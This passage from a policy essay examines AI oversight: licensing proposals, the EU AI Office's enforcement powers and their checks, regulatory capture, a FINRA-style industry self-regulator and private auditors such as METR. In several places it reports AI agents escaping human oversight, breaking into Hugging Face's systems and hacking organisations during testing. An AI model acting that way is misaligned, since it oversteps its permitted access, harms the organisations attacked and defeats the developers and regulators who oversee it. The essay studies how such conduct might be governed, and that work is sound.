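Even if Congress can't protect the regulator's director from dismissal, it can still protect the director's decisions. It could require the regulator to record every contact with the White House about a pending application, and to decide on a written record that a court can inspect. It could also require the president to tell Congress why a director had been dismissed, though this may be a weak protection in practice. Federal law already required thirty days' notice and reasons before a president removed an inspector general, but Trump dismissed inspectors general in January 2025 without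 giving that notice.

### Whether licensing is worth the danger

The best-known early case for licensing frontier models is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors. Some of them worked for leading developers, and one, Jade Leung, later became chief technology officer of UK AISI. The paper starts from three features of frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and copies can spread quickly. A regulator that acts only after the damage may therefore act too late, since nobody can recall a model whose weights are on thousands of private computers.

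Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were doing. One enforcement option was licensing, which they compared with the treatment of other dangerous industries. They acknowledged that licensing could slow useful innovation and help established companies, and wanted to confine it to the few most capable models.

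In September 2026 a broader coalition, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking the government to set mandatory safety standards and require independent audits. They argued that companies could not be trusted to write their own standards, and cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. But a government could enforce standards by fining companies after a violation instead of licensing them beforehand, so the case for standards is stronger than the case for licensing.

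Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues within days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a general-purpose model is more like a computer than a weapon, because its harm depends on how people use it, and that a regulator could make it safe only by controlling every use. In his view, strict licensing would leave the most powerful models to large companies, governments and anyone who stole them, while everybody else used restricted versions. Howard thought this concentration of power could be worse than the misuse licensing was supposed to prevent. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep development open, so that many people could study the models and build defences.

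Events in 2026 gave Howard's objection some support. Only selected organisations had access to Mythos 5, and the White House's framework lets officials and trusted partners use new models before the public can. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 on its own initiative, so power over the best models can become concentrated without a licensing regulator. The proposal to regulate only harmful uses works against people whom the police can find, but is less help against a foreign criminal group that has downloaded a model able to break into hospital computer systems. Howard's objection is strongest against licences for development, like the growth limits in the SAFE AI draft, and weaker against a temporary hold on releasing one unusually dangerous model.

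Neel Guha and colleagues asked in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023) whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing would achieve what their supporters wanted. They found two recurring problems. A proposal may not address the harm that prompted it. For example, a government can learn from registration who has trained a large model, but not whether the model is dangerous. A proposal may also serve one aim at the expense of another, as when a check for bias requires a company to collect more personal data. Licensing also needs officials with enough expertise and a workable definition of "safe".

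The American bills have narrowed their aims since 2023. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out bias, privacy and most everyday errors, which avoids many of the conflicts that Guha and colleagues described. But safety is still hard to define. Under the bill's July text, independent assessors would judge whether a developer's precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of an epidemic. A licensing regulator that used this standard could defend almost any decision, and a court would have little basis for overruling it.

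Established developers do not always want to be licensed, even though licensing might give them an advantage over newcomers. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to block than it is today.

A licence is easiest to justify where a mistake would be irreversible, as when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that can build weapons. A few months' delay then does less harm than a wrong approval. The drug-trial rule seems better for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did in June. Under that rule, the developer would notify the regulator and could release the model after thirty days unless officials ordered a hold, with written reasons and a prompt hearing.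 An understaffed regulator might then let a dangerous model through, but it could not put a small company out of business by failing to respond.

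## The European AI Office: a regulator with legal powers and formal checks

Europe already has much of what the three American bills would create. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office in Brussels has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order them off the European market and fine developers that break the rules. Its powers come from a statute, the EU's AI Act, and the companies it pursues can challenge it in court. But the office is part of the European Commission, the EU's political executive, rather than an independent agency. The Commission also negotiates trade deals and is trying to build up a European AI industry.

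### A regulator inside a political executive

The AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, and its references to the office legally mean the Commission, as the annotated text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* shows. *Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office but can still reorganise its departments. The office is part of the Commission's digital department, and the responsible commissioner is Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technological sovereignty.

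The Act requires more independence of national regulators, which supervise most AI systems but not the underlying models. Under *Article 70*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, these authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give them adequate money and enough staff who understand AI, and must report on those resources every two years. Article 70 places no such duties on the Commission. But governments have been slow to set up national supervision. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found only eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March, although all 27 were due the previous August.

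The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so Virkkunen does not answer to Finland, her home country, or to France, where the developer Mistral is based. But the AI Office has no comparable independence from the rest of the Commission. It does badly on the four points that Scholten suggests checking: it is not a separate institution, and the Commission picks its head, controls its money and sets its priorities.

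One reason for this arrangement is that the EU's judges have, since *Meroni* (1958), limited how much discretion the Commission may hand to outside bodies. An independent agency might therefore have lacked the authority to ban a model. Central enforcement also avoids a weakness of EU data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that critics have faulted some of these authorities for limited resources and inconsistent decisions.

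### From the first request to the fine

Suppose an American company sells access to a model in Europe, and newspapers report that criminals used it to shut down a hospital's computers. The model is capable enough to count as posing "systemic risk", so the company must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The AI Office might begin with an informal "structured dialogue" and could then request the company's safety records under Article 91. In the request, it must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

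If the records are not enough, the office can test the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting the AI Board, a committee of member states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets the Commission demand every level of access that the company's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and source code. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers were trying. Britain's testers get this kind of access only if the company agrees. The company may object that an outside expert isn't independent, for example because of a recent contract with a competitor, but it cannot veto the appointment.

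If the tests show that the model's safeguards are easy to get around, *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that the company fix the problem, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. The word "request" is misleading, because a company that ignores one risks a fine. Oddly, the condition for withdrawing a model, the harshest measure, is looser than the condition for reducing a systemic risk. The Commission can demand steps to reduce such a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but it can demand a withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". The company can try to avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the matter.

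If the Commission wants to impose a fine, it opens formal proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company gets at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It also receives the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but they cannot see the Commission's internal papers. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can have in EU competition cases, and the same institution investigates, accuses and decides.

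The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 per cent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. For a start-up with annual sales of €20 million, the maximum would be €15 million, three-quarters of its sales, although any fine has to be proportionate. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds documents or refuses access to its model.

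The company then has about two months to challenge the fine in the EU's General Court, and can appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a challenge carries some risk.

The company can sue before it is fined. The EU treaties let anyone who receives a binding Commission decision ask the court to annul it, and that should include an order to hand over source code or withdraw a model. Judges review such orders less closely than fines. They check whether the Commission followed the law and reasoned properly, but rarely replace its technical judgement with their own. The order stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

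In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. This is the closest European equivalent of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, though developers have better protections. The Commission must point to a breach of published law, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that developers also have the procedural rights of EU product-safety law. These include written grounds and a hearing, either beforehand or, in urgent cases, as soon as possible afterwards. But the regulation sets no date on which an emergency ban expires.

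A developer could also argue that the Commission gave itself this power. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention emergency bans, and the Act authorised the Commission only to write detailed arrangements and safeguards. The argument might well fail, because in *Camera Care* (1980) the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission had an unwritten power to order interim measures in competition cases.

### Who can check the Commission

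Six bodies have some hold over the Commission's AI decisions:

| Body | What it can do | Who can bring it a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice, including the General Court | Annul a decision; cancel, cut or raise a fine | The company concerned; others only if the decision affects them directly and individually |
| European Parliament | Put questions that the Commission must answer, open an inquiry, dismiss all the commissioners together | Any EU citizen or resident, by petition |
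| European Ombudsman | Demand documents and recommend changes, but not order them | Any EU citizen, resident or registered organisation |
| Court of Auditors | Demand financial and other records and publish its findings | Nobody has a right to an audit |
| AI Board | Give advice before the office evaluates a model, without a veto | No public complaints; member states sit on it |
| Scientific panel | Warn of systemic risks and ask for an information request, which the Commission may decline | No public complaints; it acts on its own experts' concerns |

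Only the court can reverse a decision. Parliament's strongest power, dismissing the whole Commission, is too drastic for ordinary use. It takes two-thirds of the votes cast, and few members would use it over one AI case. Parliamentary questions and inquiries are more practical. The Ombudsman reports to Parliament, as in Bovens's example. The auditors could establish whether the AI Office spends its money well, but they would not decide whether a model is dangerous.

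The scientific panel is less independent of the Commission than it sounds, because the Commission selects its members. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that there are 60 of them. The panel mainly provides expertise, but an official who ignored its warning about a model would be under pressure to explain why if the model later caused harm.

The public has fewer rights than developers. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to complain about the AI systems that the office supervises, but not about breaches of the main duties on general-purpose models, in Articles 53 to 55. Only companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain formally about those breaches, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). People who work with developers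 can use an anonymous whistleblower tool. The hospital in the example could file a complaint about the model rules only if it had built its own AI system on the model, and its patients could not file one.

A patient could still write to the office, petition Parliament or complain to the Ombudsman about how officials handled the letter. A national authority could ask the Commission to act if that would help with its own work. None of these steps could force the Commission to open an investigation. The EU therefore falls short of Pettit's standard of an equal chance to object, because developers have a much better chance than the people their models might hurt.

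### OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test

The first inquiries began soon after the powers took effect. They followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's disclosure on 31 July that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Virkkunen confirmed in September that the Commission had sent requests for information to selected developers but did not name them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

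In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as under investigation. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Virkkunen said the office's requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

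As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or possibly January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies.

The companies may have a good defence. Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Article 2 also exempts research and testing before release. Lawyers told reporters in October that the Act might not apply, because both incidents happened during tests.

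Article 2 makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but this fits an accidental escape poorly, even one in which an agent breaks into another company's servers, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory. The Commission's more promising argument, which Bloomberg's sources described, is that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research. A developer with a systemic-risk model on sale has to assess and reduce that model's risks, and one of the Act's recitals refers to measures across a model's lifecycle. If the agents ran on models already on sale in Europe, or on close relatives of them, an escape is decent evidence that the developer did this badly. If they ran only on unreleased models, the lawyers' reading is probably better.

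*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models alongside their papers may fall under the Act, because posting a model online can take it outside the research exemption. The lawyers' reading could therefore have the strange result that a doctoral student sharing a model on Hugging Face has legal duties that a company secretly testing a far more capable agent does not.

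If the exemption covers these tests, the AI Office cannot act at the stage when the agents escaped. If the Commission reads the exemption narrowly, it will expand its own powers by interpretation, which is a kind of mission creep. The company can at least ask a court to decide whether the exemption applies, whereas no court ever ruled on whether the June export order was lawful.

### Tariffs and industrial policy

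The European Commission decides whether to fine American AI developers, and it also negotiates tariffs with Washington. In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for large digital platforms, Tech Policy Press reported. President Trump responded by threatening "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the US administration might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. A commissioner worried about car exports could reasonably question whether fining OpenAI was worth the risk of tariffs.

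There is no public evidence that the Commission has dropped or softened an AI case for this reason. It fined Google knowing that earlier fines had angered Trump, and then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after his threat. But the Commission could still make such a trade, and it would be hard to detect. It "may" open a case but never has to, and it can settle one through a private dialogue. It could also postpone a decision until after a round of trade talks without recording why.

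The Commission could also face pressure to favour European developers. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes enforcement as part of a strategy that combines regulation with record investment in AI infrastructure inside the EU. If the Commission wants European developers to succeed, it has a motive to be strict with their American rivals and patient with Mistral. An outsider could test for this bias by comparing how long similar cases took and what commitments the Commission accepted, but only if it published enough about them.

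Some political influence is legitimate. In July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Elected politicians voted for the delay and published their reasons, which makes it legitimate even though critics may dislike it. A telephone call asking Virkkunen to leave one company alone would not be legitimate in the same way, because it would involve no vote and no published reasons.

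### Too few people

The other criticism is that the AI Office has too few staff to do much with its powers. The European Commission says the office has more than 125 staff, but many of them work on other tasks, such as promoting innovation. According to Politis, the two units that enforce the rules have 71 people. The Commission expects about 40 more posts to become available during 2027, probably the same increase that McNeil reported in July as 38 extra staff. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

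The Digital Omnibus added to the office's work by making it responsible for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and for those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks the office to act on one of these systems, the office has four months to say whether it will, and must give reasons if it will not. This accountability is useful, but replying takes staff time.

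A small office can still achieve something. The Commission took only a few months to open its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Christoph argues that this made companies take the law more seriously. None of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. However, the team behind those cases was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition law. Few outside experts can evaluate a frontier model, and the rules on conflicts of interest exclude some of them.

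An overstretched office is likely to rely on what companies choose to tell it. The Commission has promised to place more trust in developers that sign its code of practice, which industry helped to draft, and to ask more questions of those that don't, such as Meta. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, will normally get less scrutiny.

The shortage of staff also makes political interference easier to hide. If the Commission let an inquiry lapse to avoid a tariff, it could plausibly say that its staff were busy. The Commission can drop an inquiry without a formal decision if it has only requested information. Once it opens proceedings, it has to adopt a decision to close them, although it has no deadline for doing so. That is a reason to prefer formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to a long exchange of letters, even if the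 Commission ends up clearing both.

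## Capture by developers and the plan for an industry self-regulator

Europe's AI Office relies on developers partly because it is short of staff. In Washington, officials have considered letting developers set up a self-regulatory organisation, which would be funded by the companies it oversees.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83*, a newsletter on AI safety. Duball describes it as a four-point plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking. Outsiders would assess these controls, and a committee of each company's board would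 review reports on them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A company's board is a forum in Bovens's sense because it can question and dismiss managers, but it answers to shareholders. A hospital harmed by the company's model cannot summon the board. The accord also depends heavily on companies listening to their own staff. Duball notes that the New York Times reported at about the same time that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

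The accord did not create a self-regulator. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under his AI czar, Jay Clayton. The force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Four days later, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

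In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) compares the proposed regulator to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that regulates American brokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal days earlier. Independent technical experts would review models, the industry would pay, and the federal government would supervise. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both praised it.

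Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that taking part would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The self-regulator would then have licensing power over the companies that fund it.

A draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation circulated inside the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. No charter, board or rulebook was publicly known by early December. It is therefore unsettled who would write the rules, whether the SEC or Clayton's group would supervise them, and what would happen to a developer that ignored them. Trump could invite companies to join such a body, but he would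 almost certainly need Congress to make membership compulsory.

### How an industry captures its overseer

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. He reasoned that a few companies with a lot to gain are more likely to organise than a large public whose members each lose a little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people a dollar each and earns five companies $20 million each. Hardly anyone will write to a senator over a dollar, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists, so politicians hear mostly from the companies.

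Stigler tested this theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and also where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. This pattern fits a contest between organised interests better than a neutral effort to protect roads. But the theory does not easily explain why Congress deregulated airlines in the late 1970s over the objections of most large carriers, and then abolished their regulator.

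The free-market think tank R Street applies a later version of the theory to AI. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both favoured bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers for profit. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and large developers to the bootleggers, because large developers gain if costly rules burden smaller rivals. Companies that don't exist yet can't lobby against such rules. The argument shows that large developers have a motive to seek these rules, but R Street does not identify an AI rule they obtained in this way. The FRONTIER Act is a poor example, since most of its duties fall only on the largest developers.

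Capture can happen without lobbying. A developer knows far more about its model than an official who has had it for two weeks. If the official wants to know whether a strange test result reflects a real danger or a fault in the test, the quickest way to find out is to ask the developer. Even if the developer answers honestly, over many such conversations the official may come to adopt its view of which risks are serious.

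Staff also move between the two sides. Collin Burns, for example, came to the American testing centre from Anthropic. An official who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it, but may also try to impress it by being good at the job. To separate these motives, Ed deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). On average, lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had been tougher enforcers, though the study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. AI testing is a different profession, so the study is only a reason not to assume that every move is corrupting.

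People who trained in the same places and go to the same conferences may also see things alike. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing in Carpenter and Moss's book, called this cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's outlook because they identify with its members, admire them or know them socially. It is the hardest kind of capture to prove, because a captured official will say the same things as one persuaded by good arguments.

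### Evidence of influence on AI rules

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reached the agenda, 13 described direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence through academic research, and nine mentioned companies managing information. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals and too little on others.

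These interviews record what well-placed people thought before the export order, the government reviews and the accord. With 17 interviews, the counts show which channels the experts thought of most often, but not which mattered most. The experts feared that capture would make rules too weak, whereas R Street expects it to make them too strict. Both are possible, but a determined critic can use the two claims together to call almost any AI law captured, unless the critic has to meet Carpenter and Moss's test.

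In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used earlier research and media reports to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, then found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence over how people talk and think about AI, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The arguments that most often accompanied these were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint in regulating.

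The list is useful for knowing where to look for capture, but the total of 249 instances in 100 articles does not measure how often companies succeed in bending a rule, because news articles over-represent conflict. Some of the mechanisms are also not necessarily capture. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking copyright law, but it has not captured the copyright office, and the claim that "regulation stifles innovation" is sometimes true.

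The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Model developers also had separate workshops with the lead drafters. In *Coded for privileged access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl drew on lobbying papers and interviews with participants to argue that these workshops gave large technology companies an advantage over everyone else.

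Access was fairly clearly unequal in this case, but it is less clear whether that changed the code. During the drafting, large-scale illegal discrimination moved from the list of risks that developers had to assess to a list they could consider. The final code, published in July 2025, singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A narrower list suited developers, but it also suited safety researchers who wanted testers to concentrate on catastrophes. Developers did not get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign.

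Because the Commission published the drafts, outsiders can see when each change happened. To show that developers caused a change, they would also need the developers' written comments and a record of the workshops. If a clause disappeared straight after developers objected to it, and the drafters gave no other reason, that would be decent evidence. This would probably be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since even the narrower code gives the AI Office something to hold developers to.

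### What FINRA has that the AI plan lacks

FINRA is a private, non-profit company, but federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to it. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion normally puts a broker out of business, whereas a developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could keep selling its model.

The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, may change or delete them, and can remove FINRA's directors for cause. A broker that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, which considers the case afresh, and finally to a federal appeals court. Every three years Congress's audit office examines how well the SEC supervises FINRA. Few private bodies answer to so many others, although the appeals often take years. The public has less access, because the Freedom of Information Act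 does not apply to FINRA. If an AI self-regulator were set up the same way, a group like Protect Democracy could not use the act to demand its rules from it directly.

Alpine Securities, a small Utah broker, has tested in court whether even this much supervision is enough. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told it to stop certain practices. Alpine appealed, and in 2023 FINRA accused it of disobeying the order to stop and began a faster proceeding that could have expelled it before the SEC could review the decision. Alpine sued, arguing that a private company was using government power without the controls the Constitution requires.

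In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine through the fast procedure until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The court thought Alpine would likely succeed in showing that a private body may not take such a drastic step without government supervision. It let the proceeding continue and did not decide whether FINRA's whole structure is lawful. Judge Justin Walker would have halted the proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

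This is a problem for Hassabis's last stage. If a private body could keep a model off the American market, and no government agency could review the decision before it took effect, a developer would have a good argument that the body was unlawful. Congress could address that objection by having an agency review the body's decisions quickly. But the agency would need people able to judge the model, and a shortage of such people in government is one of the main reasons for proposing a self-regulator.

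Designers of the AI body should also worry that it would depend on far fewer members than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so none of them can do it much damage by complaining about fees. The accord has six signatories, and if they shared the cost equally, one company's departure would remove a sixth of the budget. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that no FINRA inspection has ever produced information that was a national security asset, whereas an AI body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

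FINRA's history also includes an unusually well-documented case of industry influence. Its predecessor, the NASD, both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, which is how dealers make money, at a quarter of a dollar or more.

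The SEC investigated and found in 1996 that the NASD had failed to oversee Nasdaq adequately and that dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The NASD had to accept 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation in its governance. The two economists could prompt the investigation because dealers' quotes were on record. If an AI self-regulator kept its test results private, nobody outside could notice that it was being lenient with its members.

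### Whether developers should regulate themselves

Expertise is the best argument for the plan. A body funded by the largest developers could pay competitive salaries and buy enough computing power to test models properly, which the American testing centre would struggle to do on its small budget. It could also act quickly. The EU took more than three years to turn a proposal into the AI Act and had to wait another two before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, whereas six companies signed the White House accord on the day of a meeting.

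Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls, which is reasonable after Burns's dismissal from the testing centre. But a self-regulator that exists only because Clayton permits it would still be subject to White House influence, and could end up dependent on both the president and the industry.

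Self-regulation has worked in at least one dangerous industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with making the plants safer. Executives knew that an accident at any plant could ruin them all, and they saw how their plants compared with others. The institute could also rely on a government regulator with the power to close a plant.

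Self-regulation worked less well in the chemical industry, whose Responsible Care programme asked companies to follow a code of environmental practice. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were cutting their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. They attributed this to the lack of penalties, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. The accord has outside audits, which Responsible Care lacked in those years, but it has no penalties either.

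AI developers have some of the nuclear companies' reasons to watch one another, since a disaster involving one model could bring harsh rules for all. But they compete fiercely, while the nuclear companies had local monopolies. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said after the White House meeting that developers were "moving together as one". If the six signatories wrote the safety tests, the tests could unintentionally favour companies with thousands of staff and their own data centres over small rivals. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, uses the history of finance to argue that self-regulators can be part of AI regulation but never replace the rest of it. The nuclear case supports this, because the government regulator stayed in place.

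### Remedies for capture

A public majority on the board is the obvious safeguard, and FINRA has had one for years. The Council on Foreign Relations warned in July of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change and the board slowly moves away from public priorities. Bureaucracy Times reports that FINRA asked the SEC in November to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, and to allow industry majorities on the nominations and regulatory policy committees. The audit committee would keep its public majority.

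FINRA argues that circumstances have changed because the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006 and professional staff now control enforcement. That is a fair point about the old conflict, but brokers still have an interest in how strictly FINRA regulates them. No SEC decision on the matter had been reported by late November. Whatever the SEC decides, Congress should write a public majority for an AI body into law, so that the body's members and a friendly agency could not remove it by themselves.

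Industry funding is harder to fix. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes separating the work of defining "safe" from the work of testing, and paying for the definitions entirely from non-industry sources. Developers could still fund shared testing equipment. This would protect the definition of "safe", which is the most valuable thing to capture because a developer that shapes it has no need to bribe a tester. For the rest of the budget, a compulsory levy would work better than voluntary fees because a company could not withdraw its money after a bad result.

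R Street would rather have several private overseers compete, because it expects users to trust the most credible one. It mentions credit-rating agencies as an example of private governance. The Council on Foreign Relations cites the same agencies as a warning, because the companies issuing securities paid for the ratings, and public trust in the system collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Competition helps when the people who rely on a rating choose the rater, but developers often choose their own private auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to compete on leniency.

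In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group access to everything the regulator sees, a seat in its negotiations and the right to sue. Under this proposal, a consumer organisation would have joined the developers' workshops on the EU code. The group might itself be captured or be one of R Street's Baptists, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to let rival groups compete for its place. The remedy would be slow, and some test results would have to stay confidential. But it would address the imbalance Stigler described by giving the 100 million people who each have a dollar at stake a paid representative.

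## Private auditors of AI companies and who audits them

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. About two weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was getting roughly the same access as Anthropic's employees. Private auditors like METR can see things that American officials have no legal power to demand. But no federal law specifies who may act as an AI auditor, and the company being audited usually decides how much the auditor sees.

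### What an audit examines

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as a rigorous outside check that uses non-public information to test a developer's safety and security claims and to assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

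They also want auditors to examine the whole company, not only its models. If a developer says its new model won't help with cyberattacks, a tester can check this by typing requests into the public chatbot. An auditor would also ask whether employees use a version without the safeguards, whether anybody reads the monitoring system's alerts, and how often managers have overruled the safety team. To find out, the auditor needs to interview staff and see the model's inner workings and the records of training and management decisions.

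Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Even a good audit can go out of date within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that a finding lapse automatically once its key assumptions no longer hold.

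### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company was unlikely to have overlooked severe misalignment (the pursuit of aims the developer didn't intend) in its models. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of 15 July. In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

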